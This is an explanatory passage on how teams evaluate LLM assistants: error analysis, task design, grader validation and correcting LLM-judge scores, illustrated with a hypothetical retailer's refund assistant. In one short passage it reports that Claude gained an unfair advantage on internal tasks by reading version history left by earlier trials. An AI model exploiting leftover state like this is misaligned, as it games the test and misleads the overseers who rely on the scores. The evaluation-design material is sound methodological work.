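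Component evals test one step at a time. To test the search, the team writes questions, records the passage that answers each one, and counts how often the search returns that passage. To test the choice of action, the team gives the model the correct passage directly, so a bad search can't cause the failure. *Your Agent Evolved. Your Evals Didn't* (Bhatawdekar, 2026) lists four points where such a system can fail: it can extract the wrong details from the request, it can retrieve the wrong text, it can give the model more text than the model can use, and the model can reason badly about good text. Bhatawdekar works for Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, but the advice to check each stage doesn't depend on the product.

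The component scores also help the team decide what to fix first. By the same arithmetic, a perfect search would raise the overall rate from 86 to about 90 percent, while perfect tool calls would raise it to less than 88. CACE is a reason to distrust these predictions, so the team still has to test the whole assistant after the repair.

This division of labour works best when the steps are fixed. An agent that chooses its own steps may search twice in one trial and not at all in the next, and Bhatawdekar notes that repeated runs can reach the same correct answer by very different routes. The retailer can still test the search tool and the payment tool separately, but it has to rely more on the traces to evaluate the agent's decisions about when to use them.

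### The user is part of the system

Whether a customer gets help depends on the customer as well as the complete assistant. The customer has to describe the problem, understand the reply and act on it. The clearest evidence of how much can go wrong in these steps comes from an Oxford-led randomised medical study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined being that patient at home. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others had supplied the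 lists of relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario and the questions directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

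The transcripts show that information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of cases, well below their score when tested alone, partly because users left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opening messages gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. Many participants also left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct only slightly more often. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

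Some of the gap comes from how the comparison was set up. The models alone started with a complete description that no real patient would type, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, which gave them few chances of a match. Participants were also acting out a scenario, without the pain or fear that might make a real patient more careful or less careful. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models. But these objections don't explain why people with a model did worse than people without one.

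Physicians working with a system can also be much less accurate than the system alone. In the *RareLens* test, physicians working with the system were right at every stage in 10.0 percent of rare cases, compared with 21.3 percent for the system alone and 0.8 percent for physicians working unaided.

Later work suggests that an assistant's design can recover some of the information users leave out. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a Google assistant and asked them to describe their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was about 28 percent higher on average, judged against the diagnoses participants reported receiving from their own doctors. Breda and colleagues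 graded the assistant's list but not what users concluded from it, so their result bears on the first loss in the Oxford study but not the second.

A model can ask questions before giving advice and still miss the important ones. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three models four cases that opened with vague messages. In 9 of 12 conversations without special instructions, the models offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When instructed to gather the key facts first, they never did this. But in the case of a patient who was vomiting and had skipped an insulin dose, only one of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication, even with the instruction. Each case was run once per condition, so these counts are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

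A language model can play the user in place of a person, as it does in the retailer's evaluation harness. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their scenarios, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the human participants, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Exam scores were also poor predictors of how people would do, since models that scored above 80 percent on questions about the same conditions sometimes had human users who scored below 20 percent.

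Testing customer service agents poses a similar problem. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a retailer that tests only with simulated customers will know least about how well its assistant serves those people.

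## How is an evaluation set built?

The cracked kettle, the $140 coat and the two $60 lamps are guesses about what the retailer's assistant might get wrong. A team can invent a few dozen such cases in an afternoon, and some will turn out to matter. But nobody guessed that the search component was returning an old policy page with a seven-day limit, and someone had to read a trace to find out. Many practitioners therefore build their evaluation sets from what the system has already done, using a procedure called error analysis. They read traces, note what went wrong, group the notes and count them. Husain and his co-author Shreya Shankar, who have taught evals to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, consider error analysis the most important activity in the field.

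### Reading the traces

Suppose the assistant has served a small share of the retailer's customers for two weeks and logged 3,000 conversations. Nobody will read them all, so the team picks about 100. A random sample gives every conversation the same chance of being picked, but a small sample can miss rare cases. Husain and Shankar also suggest grouping similar conversations and taking some from each group, looking at extremes such as very long conversations, or starting with those that drew complaints. Complaints can miss failures, because a customer who believed a false promise may not have checked their bank account yet, so every batch should include some random conversations.

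The reader should know the business. At the retailer this is the manager of the refunds desk, who writes a free note on anything that looks wrong from the customer's side:

- "Says the money is on its way. No refund in the table."
- "Refused, said 7 days. It's 30."
- "Asked for the order number. She gave it in her first message."
- "Coat went to staff but the note just says 'refund request'."

Social scientists call this open coding, which means labelling raw text without a fixed list of categories. Husain and Shankar advise reviewers to diagnose causes later, because doing so now slows the reading and the team doesn't yet know which problems deserve it. They also want reviewers to note problems that aren't the model's fault. In their example, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, because it has no way to fetch one. A reviewer judging only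 the model would skip this, even though it leaves the customer without a link.

Husain and Shankar tell people to annotate at least the first 30 traces themselves, even though a language model could write such notes in minutes, because a model's early guesses can bias a reader who hasn't formed a view. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly objects to starting with a ready-made LLM judge, which it says would "automate someone else's taxonomy". After the first 30, a coding agent can search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the manager accepts or rejects each suggestion. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that, as a person annotates, updates the list of failure types and rechecks earlier traces for each new pattern.

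Some researchers also leave the first reading to language models. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), five models separately coded the failures of research agents, and a second round combined their codes. That is a reasonable way to save work in a study of many agents, but the retailer would lose more by doing it, because its manager knows things about its customers that the model doesn't.

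### Grouping, counting and stopping

The next step, axial coding, sorts the notes into kinds of failure. A model can propose the groups, but a person has to check them. Husain and Shankar give the example of a model that groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues, although one is a stability problem and the other a speed problem.

Cases that are hard to classify can help improve the failure categories. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme with six categories of inadequate checking and an "other" category, where judges could put anything that didn't fit and explain why. The researchers then used those cases to revise the definitions. When two reviewers classify the same trace differently, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats the disagreement as evidence about the categories, and recommends keeping the original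 annotations so that later changes stay visible.

Suppose the manager finds a failure in 31 of the 100 traces and counts only the first one in each.

| Kind of failure | Traces | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a valid claim because of the old policy page | 9 | Deletes the page and keeps one task with a nine-day-old claim |
| Asked for details the customer had already given | 7 | Adds a line to the prompt, and writes tasks only if the problem persists |
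| Sent staff a note without the facts they need | 6 | Writes four tasks with claims above $100, in which an LLM judge checks the note |
| Offered no way to track a return | 4 | Builds the feature |
| Said a refund had gone through when the payment had failed | 3 | Writes five tasks in which the payment service times out or rejects the payment |
| Split a claim above $100 into two refunds | 2 | Decides what the policy is, then writes two tasks, one of them about the lamps |

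The false promises are near the bottom of the table, but they get the most tasks because an evaluation set has to account for how much harm each failure does as well as how often it occurs. A customer who has to repeat an order number loses half a minute, while one who waits for money that isn't coming may miss a bill payment.

These counts are also poor estimates of how often customers meet each problem, because the team chose varied traces and the coding agent then searched for more examples of problems the manager had already found. Three false promises in this set do not mean that 3 percent of customers receive one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that estimating those rates takes a separate sampling design, and that around 100 traces are too few to estimate the rate of a rare problem precisely.

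The team can stop reading when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing ones, a point that researchers call theoretical saturation. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws in code that agents had repaired, used a stricter rule and ended coding when two consecutive batches of 50 traces had produced no new codes. Even this rule can miss rare failures. A failure that affects one conversation in 100 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 100 random traces (0.99 to the power of 100), and one that affects three in 100 has about a 5 percent chance. Saturation is therefore decent evidence that the team has found the common failures, but weak evidence about the rare ones.

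### From failures to tasks

Several rows of the table lead to a repair and few or no evaluation tasks. Husain and Shankar recommend fixing obvious gaps first, since many teams find that they never specified the preference their model failed to follow. Automated graders are for failures that remain after the fix, although a one-line code check is usually worth having anyway.

The table gives twelve tasks. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The retailer can find the rest in its bug tracker, its support queue and the checks developers already do by hand before a release. A small set is enough at this stage because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which show up even in a few tasks.

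Other recommended sizes look inconsistent with this one until one sees what they count.

| Purpose | Recommended size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the kinds of failure | About 100 varied traces, at least 30 of them annotated without a model's help | Husain and Shankar |
| A first set of tasks | 20 to 50, from real failures | Anthropic |
| Building and checking an LLM judge | 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure | Husain and Shankar |
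| A set to run on every change | 50 to 200 cases | Commey |

All of these are rules of thumb. The judge needs the most examples because the team has to measure how often it misses a failure and how often it raises a false alarm, using labels that weren't used to write its prompt. Husain and Shankar ask for at least 50 passing and 50 failing examples. If false promises turned up in 3 percent of traces, the team would have to read nearly 1,700 random traces to find 50. The retailer would do better to search its logs for payment errors, or to make the test payment service fail on purpose.

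### What makes a task good

Anthropic suggests checking a task's wording by asking whether two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. "The assistant should handle the late claim sympathetically" would fail this test. Two managers would agree more often if they judged the reply against "the reply refuses the refund, gives the date on which the window closed, and doesn't suggest that an exception is possible."

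A team can do this and still follow Husain and Shankar's advice that most companies should let one expert decide what counts as good. The expert decides whether two broken lamps are one claim or two, and then a colleague grades a few trials to check whether the written criterion makes that decision clear.

Each task also needs a reference solution, a known output that should pass every grader. For the kettle task, a developer could script a run that checks the customer's identity, pays $64 once and sends an accurate reply. If a grader rejects this run, the grader contains a mistake. Runs that should fail, such as one that pays twice, are just as useful, because a grader that accepts everything will also accept the reference solution.

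Everything the graders check should be stated somewhere the system can find it. An audit of Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, found tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked one particular location. In a product, the requirements have to be in the prompt, the policy or the tool descriptions, because a customer with a broken kettle won't list the retailer's requirements. If a grader checks that the note to staff includes the delivery date, but no instruction mentions it, the task is unfair. On a public benchmark, that would be the only problem, but the retailer also writes the prompt, so it has found a gap there too.

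Faulty tasks can badly distort a score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", along with ambiguous instructions and tasks whose random results could not be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95 percent after repairs, but that result also used a less restrictive harness, so the faulty tasks may not explain the whole difference. METR, an evaluation organisation, found that some of its tasks told agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it, which penalised models for following the instructions. Anthropic advises suspecting the task first when a strong model fails every one of many trials.

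Data left over from earlier trials can invalidate the results of a well-designed task. If the evaluation harness doesn't reset the retailer's database, the $64 refund from the first trial will still be there in the second, and an assistant that does nothing will pass the check on the refunds table. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by looking through the version history left by previous trials.

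### Cases where the assistant should hold back

If the retailer's evaluation set contained only its 40 claims above $100, an assistant that sent every customer to staff would get a perfect score, and a team that kept editing the prompt to raise the score would make its assistant send more and more customers to staff. The set therefore also needs claims that the assistant should settle itself. Similarly, a test of whether a chatbot searches the web when it should also needs questions that it can answer without searching.

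The most informative of these cases lie close to the boundary. Commey calls them hard negatives, meaning inputs that resemble a positive case but require a different response. In his example, "How do I return a damaged item?" and "How do I return an item I changed my mind about?" share most of their words but fall under different policies. The retailer could pair the $140 coat with a $99 one, and a customer who asks for a refund with one who only asks how refunds work.

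Balancing the set makes the overall score harder to interpret. Suppose the assistant correctly handles 34 of 40 claims over $100 (85 percent) and 38 of 40 smaller ones (95 percent), for an overall score of 90 percent. If only one real claim in ten exceeds $100, the same assistant would handle about 94 percent of real claims correctly (0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 95). The team can avoid confusion by reporting the two rates separately. Commey also describes sets that copy the mix of real requests, for instance 40 percent order inquiries and 25 percent returns. Such a set gives a more realistic average but contains few unusual requests.

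### Synthetic cases

Before launch there are no customer messages to use, and some failures are too rare to collect even after launch. In both cases, teams use a language model to write the messages. Asking it for "some test questions" tends to produce bland, repetitive ones, so Husain and Shankar start from dimensions, meaning the ways requests differ.

The retailer might choose four dimensions:

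- reason: damaged, unwanted, wrong item, never arrived
- value: up to $100, above $100
- timing: within the refund window, too late
- manner: brief, rambling, angry

These give 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations. The team removes those that make no sense, such as a parcel that never arrived but was delivered 40 days ago. Husain and Shankar advise writing the first 20 combinations by hand, to understand the problem, before letting a model add more. In a separate step, the model turns each combination into a message. "Never arrived, above $100, within the window, rambling" might become "hi so I ordered the big espresso machine for my sister's birthday which was saturday and it STILL isn't here, it was like $180, what do I do". The team runs the messages through the complete assistant and reads the traces as before.

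Such cases can reveal a failure but not how common it is, because the team decided the mix. A quarter of the 48 combinations concern missing parcels only because the team listed four reasons. If the assistant mishandled all of them, it would fail 25 percent of the grid, but the same fault would affect 2 percent of customers if missing parcels make up 2 percent of real claims.

Synthetic messages may also be unlike anything real people write. Husain and Shankar warn against relying on synthetic cases for legal or medical documents, dialects and languages with little written material, and groups of users whom models represent poorly. The tests with simulated shoppers from four countries showed the same weakness. As soon as the team has real conversations, it should compare the synthetic ones with them.

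### Why standards change during grading

The refunds manager will probably change her criteria as she reads. At first she may accept any handover to staff that follows the policy. After reading a dozen, she may decide that making a customer tell the whole story twice is also a failure. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, for which they watched nine practitioners build graders with a prototype called EvalGen.

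All nine participants had built LLM products before. The researchers gave them a system that used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote several candidate checks for each, either as code or as prompts for an LLM judge, while the participant marked outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, the tool kept the check that best matched those marks. Participants had up to 40 minutes.

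The nine participants soon ran into what the researchers call a catch-22, because they needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then required this of only most entities after seeing what the model produced. Participants also disagreed about hashtags. One did not want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another objected only to the # symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second participant's grades. Another participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

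Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully set their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would help, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to courts, which never finish interpreting the law. This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine volunteers in one short session. Most of them also worked on a task they hadn't chosen, so their criteria may have changed partly because they were still learning the task. A manager who has made refund decisions for years would probably start with firmer standards.

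Later work supports both the finding and that reservation. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for answers in their field, first from the prompt alone and again after reading three answers. Ten lay people and five language models did the same. The experts could specify a lot beforehand. For example, one dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20 percent of the daily value of added sugar. But the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the answer was understandable until they had seen some answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2 each. Experts added some criteria in response to mistakes, as when one ruled out the paleo diet after a model had recommended it.

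Other additions are more worrying. After reading the outputs, experts, lay people and models converged on criteria that described features the outputs already had, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting. A person who reads outputs may discover a real requirement or may just get used to what the system does. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule could have been doing either. It would help if the retailer's manager wrote down what criteria she could before reading any outputs, and gave a reason whenever she later relaxed one.

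People are also inconsistent without any new evidence. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance, but individual ratings varied so much that only a change of about 4.4 points could count as a real change of opinion. The weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an idea-selecting system to the first ratings, and its apparent gains disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the unchanged idea. Judging a research idea is much harder than judging a refund, so the retailer should expect less noise.

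Two smaller pieces of evidence differ on whether evaluators' judgments stay stable. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded a model's answers over three rounds continued to drift and disagree, and tended to reward length and the number of references. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts who had helped write criteria for a chatbot made no major structural changes to those criteria after using the chatbot. Careful preparation may remove some of the drift.

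A changed criterion can make old verdicts wrong, so the manager has to regrade them. At some point the changes also have to pause, or scores won't be comparable. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) developed its categories on 100 failures, then froze the categories before labelling 384. The retailer can likewise freeze its criteria for each version of its set and save new ideas for the next one.

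### Should the evals come first?

Anthropic recommends eval-driven development for agents, in which a team writes evals for a planned ability before the agent has it and then works until the agent does well, much as programmers sometimes write a function's tests before the function itself. Writing evals early settles what counts as success, and the evals quickly show whether a newly released model can do something its predecessor couldn't. Anthropic warns that teams that wait end up reconstructing their success criteria from a live system.

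Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing graders in advance, because an LLM application can fail in endless ways and those graders will mostly test for failures that never happen. They make an exception for constraints that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anthropic also tells teams to draw their first tasks from real failures and to read transcripts regularly. Its workshop *Eval-driven agent development* (2026) starts with a working but unreliable agent and a set of ten cases. Both camps would let the retailer write tasks on the first day for the $100 limit and the identity check.

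Anthropic differs from Husain and Shankar on whether to write evals for features whose output nobody has seen yet. Anthropic uses early tasks to specify what a feature should do, which can be valuable even if the tasks predict none of the eventual failures. Husain and Shankar see evals mainly as a way to detect known failures, so they consider an eval for an imagined failure a waste of money. How much it wastes depends on the grader. A check on the refunds table takes minutes to write, whereas an LLM judge needs 100 or more labels and, by their estimate, weekly maintenance. Research on criteria drift suggests that experts can state many factual requirements in advance but often discover what they want from wording and presentation only when they see examples. The retailer therefore has good reason to write its payment tasks early and wait to build the tone judge until the manager has read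 some conversations.

The dispute has continued over newer tools. *Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes a trial of an Anthropic plugin on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin listed several possible failures and prompted the user to pick one for an eval before the user had read any conversations. It then combined four separate checks on call transfers into one verdict. Husain advised against using the plugin for now, although he found it better at discovering problems on its own than any similar tool he had tried. The plugin's author promised changes. Both sides argue from experience, not from a comparison of teams that used each approach. Both also have something to sell; Husain and Shankar, for example, teach a paid course built around error analysis.

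### Keeping the set useful

If the retailer extends its refund window from 30 days to 60, the customer in the task who asks for an exception three weeks past the old deadline now has a valid claim, but the task's grader will still fail any assistant that correctly issues the refund. Commey recommends reviewing the expected answers periodically, keeping the set under version control, and recording whether each case was invented, sampled from real use or derived from a failure.

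An evaluation set can go stale when new kinds of request appear, which is easy to miss because every old task still works. Husain and Shankar suggest repeating the error analysis on at least 100 new traces after any significant change, which in the companies they have seen means every two to four weeks. Between these analyses, someone reads 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones.

A set can also become too easy to show improvement. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's evals tested single attempts at coding and missed the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built harder evals. A team can keep the old tasks as a regression suite, but if some never fail, Husain and Shankar would run those less often or retire them, starting with the ones that need an LLM judge.

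After every such change, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. An assistant that scored 92 percent in spring and 81 percent in autumn may have improved if the autumn tasks are harder. The team could find out by running the spring version on the autumn tasks, provided they have kept a copy and the old model is still available. For trends over years, Husain and Shankar prefer business figures such as the number of customers who leave.

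Someone has to be responsible for the evaluation set. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the shared infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts contribute most of the tasks. Husain and Shankar warn against sending error analysis to an outside labelling company, because its staff don't know the product and its findings may never reach the developers. They make an exception for hiring subject experts, as AnkiHub did when it brought in fourth-year medical students to evaluate its medical content.

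The best cases often contain information that the team may not be allowed to read, such as addresses, payment details or a customer's account of an illness. Husain and Shankar would first look for customers or test users who agree to share their conversations. If that fails, staff who already have access can review the conversations as part of their normal work. The next option is redaction, but redaction software can miss personal details or remove the cause of a failure. If the assistant confused two orders because their numbers differed by one digit, replacing both numbers with "[ORDER]" hides the error. Replacing them with two invented numbers that also differ by one digit would protect the customer and keep the error visible. Fully synthetic conversations are their last resort.

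## How are outputs graded, and how is the grader checked?

The retailer needs three kinds of grader. Code checks the criteria that concern facts in a database, people grade those that need a manager's judgement, and language models grade the wording of thousands of replies that no manager has time to read.

### Code, people and models

Code is the right grader when a fixed rule can determine whether the result is correct, as in the check on the refunds table for the cracked kettle. The check costs almost nothing to run, gives the same grade every time and needs no human labels. Anthropic recommends code graders wherever possible. But they reject good results that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. If the assistant refunded $60 for the kettle and $4 for delivery as two entries, the customer would receive the right amount but the trial would still fail.

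A person is the right grader when nobody has yet written a rule for the case. Suppose a customer writes that a $90 toaster caught fire and scorched the worktop. The assistant refunds the $90, apologises and closes the conversation. Every automated check passes, because the payment is within the limit and the policy doesn't mention worktops. The manager of the refunds desk marks the trial as a failure, because after a fire someone on staff should have phoned the customer. Her time is expensive, but the team can turn her verdict into a new criterion, that reports of fire or injury go to staff, which a cheaper grader can then apply.

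An LLM judge suits criteria that people can state but can't reduce to a fixed rule, such as whether a reply matches the policy. "We'll make an exception just this once" and "I'm sure we can sort something out" might both promise a refund that the policy forbids, and no list of phrases would cover every way of making that promise.

Some checks work best when split between code and a model. In the trial where the payment timed out, the judge had only the reply and the policy, so it passed a false statement. The team could add the payment record to the judge's prompt, or it could have the judge decide only whether the reply says a refund has gone through and let code compare that answer with the refunds table. The second design uses the model only for the part that requires understanding language. Husain and Shankar advise giving a judge only the parts of the trace it needs, since extra material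 can make its verdicts worse. To find out which parts those are, a team can remove one at a time and see whether the judge's agreement with human labels changes.

### One failure per judge

The most common mistake Husain and Shankar see is asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error. If a developer asks the judge whether a reply is "good customer service", they can't tell from a fail what to fix, and two managers might weigh warmth against accuracy differently. A narrower question is "Does this reply promise the customer anything that the policy passage does not allow?" The developer can then define a promise in the prompt and give examples of replies that do and don't contain one.

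Anthropic also recommends a separate judge for each quality. It suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't invent a verdict. The retailer could send those replies to the manager.

False alarms add up when many judges grade the same reply. Suppose five judges each wrongly fail 5 percent of good replies, and their mistakes are independent. A faultless reply will pass all five only 77 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 5). Husain likes to summarise a system by the share of examples that pass every check, but a team that does this without measuring its judges' error rates could spend weeks looking for faults that don't exist.

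### Pass or fail, or marks out of five?

Husain and Shankar want every judge to return pass or fail. They argue that the difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective, that people choose middle values to avoid hard decisions, and that it takes more examples to show a real difference between average ratings. To track gradual improvement, they would split a quality into separate checks and report, for example, that a reply contained four of the five expected facts. Separate checks also give partial credit, which Anthropic recommends because an agent that verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

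Others prefer graded scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people rating text agreed more on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. In its own experiment, twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The paper compares the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using an intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the two sets of scores match exactly. The coefficient was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

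This result doesn't settle the dispute, because the experiment had no pass/fail condition. Raters could also give fractions, so the 0–5 scale had far more than six steps. Agreement depended much more on the task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging how similar two sentences are but only 0.517 for judging open-ended chatbot answers. For those answers, agreement was slightly higher on the 0–10 scale.

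The choice between pass/fail grades and a scale should depend on how the team will use the grades. Someone at the retailer has to decide whether a reply is acceptable, and would still have to decide that after seeing an average of 3.4. Pass/fail also suits promises, since a promise is either within the policy or not. A scale makes more sense for comparing the clarity of two acceptable replies, and the study gives the retailer some reason to choose 0–5 over 0–10 for this.

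### When people disagree

The judge's verdicts need a human standard to match, and people don't always agree on one. Husain and Shankar avoid much of this by letting one expert decide. A larger company may need several graders, for instance because it sells in several countries. Husain and Shankar recommend that these graders label the same examples separately before discussing them, and that the team measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance.

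Suppose two managers grade the same 100 replies. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and each fails another 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90 percent, which sounds high. But each of them fails 10 percent of replies, so two people who failed replies at random at that rate would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

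(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The low figure is fair, since at least one manager failed 15 of the replies and they agreed on only five of those.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If half the replies were bad and the managers again agreed on 90 of 100, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80. A team therefore shouldn't compare a kappa from a random sample with one from a deliberately balanced set.

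High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels, because two managers who pass everything agree perfectly. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. It notes that agreement between reviewers can fall while their labels improve, if reviewers who almost never reported a problem start to find it.

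Disagreements are most useful for improving the criterion. One manager may count "I'm sure we can sort something out" as a promise while the other doesn't. The team then writes a rule for such phrases, regrades the replies it affects, and lets the expert settle any remaining disagreements. If the team skips this step, the judge's prompt will contain the same ambiguity.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose the manager has labelled 200 replies, of which 100 contain a promise the policy doesn't allow. The team found many of the bad ones by searching the logs. Husain and Shankar would split the 200 into three sets:

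- **Training**, 40 replies. The team may put these in the judge's prompt as examples.
- **Development**, 80 replies. The team runs the judge on these, studies its mistakes, revises the prompt and repeats.
- **Test**, 80 replies. Nobody uses these until the prompt is final.

The team can't use the development set for the final measurement, even though none of its replies appears in the prompt, because each rewording to fix a mistake fits the prompt a little more closely to those 80 replies. After twenty revisions, the prompt may work well on them and poorly on new ones. If the test result is much worse than the development result, the team should revise the prompt and then label a new test set. The team should also look at some mistakes by hand before using software that tunes prompts automatically, because rewording a prompt can't correct a wrong label or supply a missing policy passage.

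The test produces two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good replies that it passes. "Positive" here means a bad reply, just as a positive result in medicine means that the test found the disease. If the judge flags 32 of 40 bad replies and passes 38 of 40 good ones, its TPR is 80 percent and its TNR is 95 percent.

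A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. If 2 percent of replies are bad, a judge that passes everything is 98 percent accurate but catches none of them. The acceptable rate of each mistake depends on how much harm it does. For the retailer, a promise the judge misses may lead to an angry customer or a refund it didn't owe, while a false alarm takes the manager a minute to read.

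### From flags to a failure rate

The share of replies that the judge flags is not the share that are bad. Here are the results for 1,000 replies at two failure rates, using the same judge:

| | 10 percent are bad | 2 percent are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 100 | 20 |
| Bad replies flagged (80 percent) | 80 | 16 |
| Good replies | 900 | 980 |
| Good replies flagged (5 percent) | 45 | 49 |
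| All flags | 125, or 12.5 percent | 65, or 6.5 percent |
| Share of flags that are false | 36 percent | 75 percent |

When 2 percent of replies are bad, three in four flags are false, because there are 49 good replies for every bad one. The judge is still useful as a filter, since a manager who reads the 65 flagged replies will find 16 of the 20 bad ones. But the flag rate, 6.5 percent, is more than three times the true failure rate. It also understates progress. If a team cut failures from 10 percent to 2 percent, the flag rate would fall by only about half.

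The team can correct the figure because it knows how flags arise. They come from bad replies at the rate TPR and from good replies at the rate 1 − TNR:

flagged rate = TPR × failure rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − failure rate)

Gathering the terms that contain the failure rate gives:

flagged rate = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × failure rate

Solving for the failure rate gives the correction:

**true failure rate = (flagged rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)**

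For the two cases in the table, this gives 0.075 / 0.75 = 10 percent and 0.015 / 0.75 = 2 percent. The divisor, TPR + TNR − 1, is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad replies at the same rate.

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). (They call a correct answer "positive", so their two rates are swapped relative to those used here.) They show that an imperfect judge's raw score is right only at the failure rate where missed failures and false alarms cancel out, which is 20 percent for the retailer's judge. The flagged rate is too high when the true failure rate is below 20 percent and too low when it is above. In their simulations, error ranges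 based on raw scores almost never contained the true value, while those based on corrected scores contained it about 95 percent of the time, as intended.

### How certain is the corrected rate?

The correction removes a bias but adds uncertainty, because the team has estimated the TPR and TNR from only 80 replies. In the retailer's terms, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use is:

```text
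variance = [ F(1 − F)/n  +  (1 − r)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/g  +  r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/b ]
           / (TPR + TNR − 1)²
```

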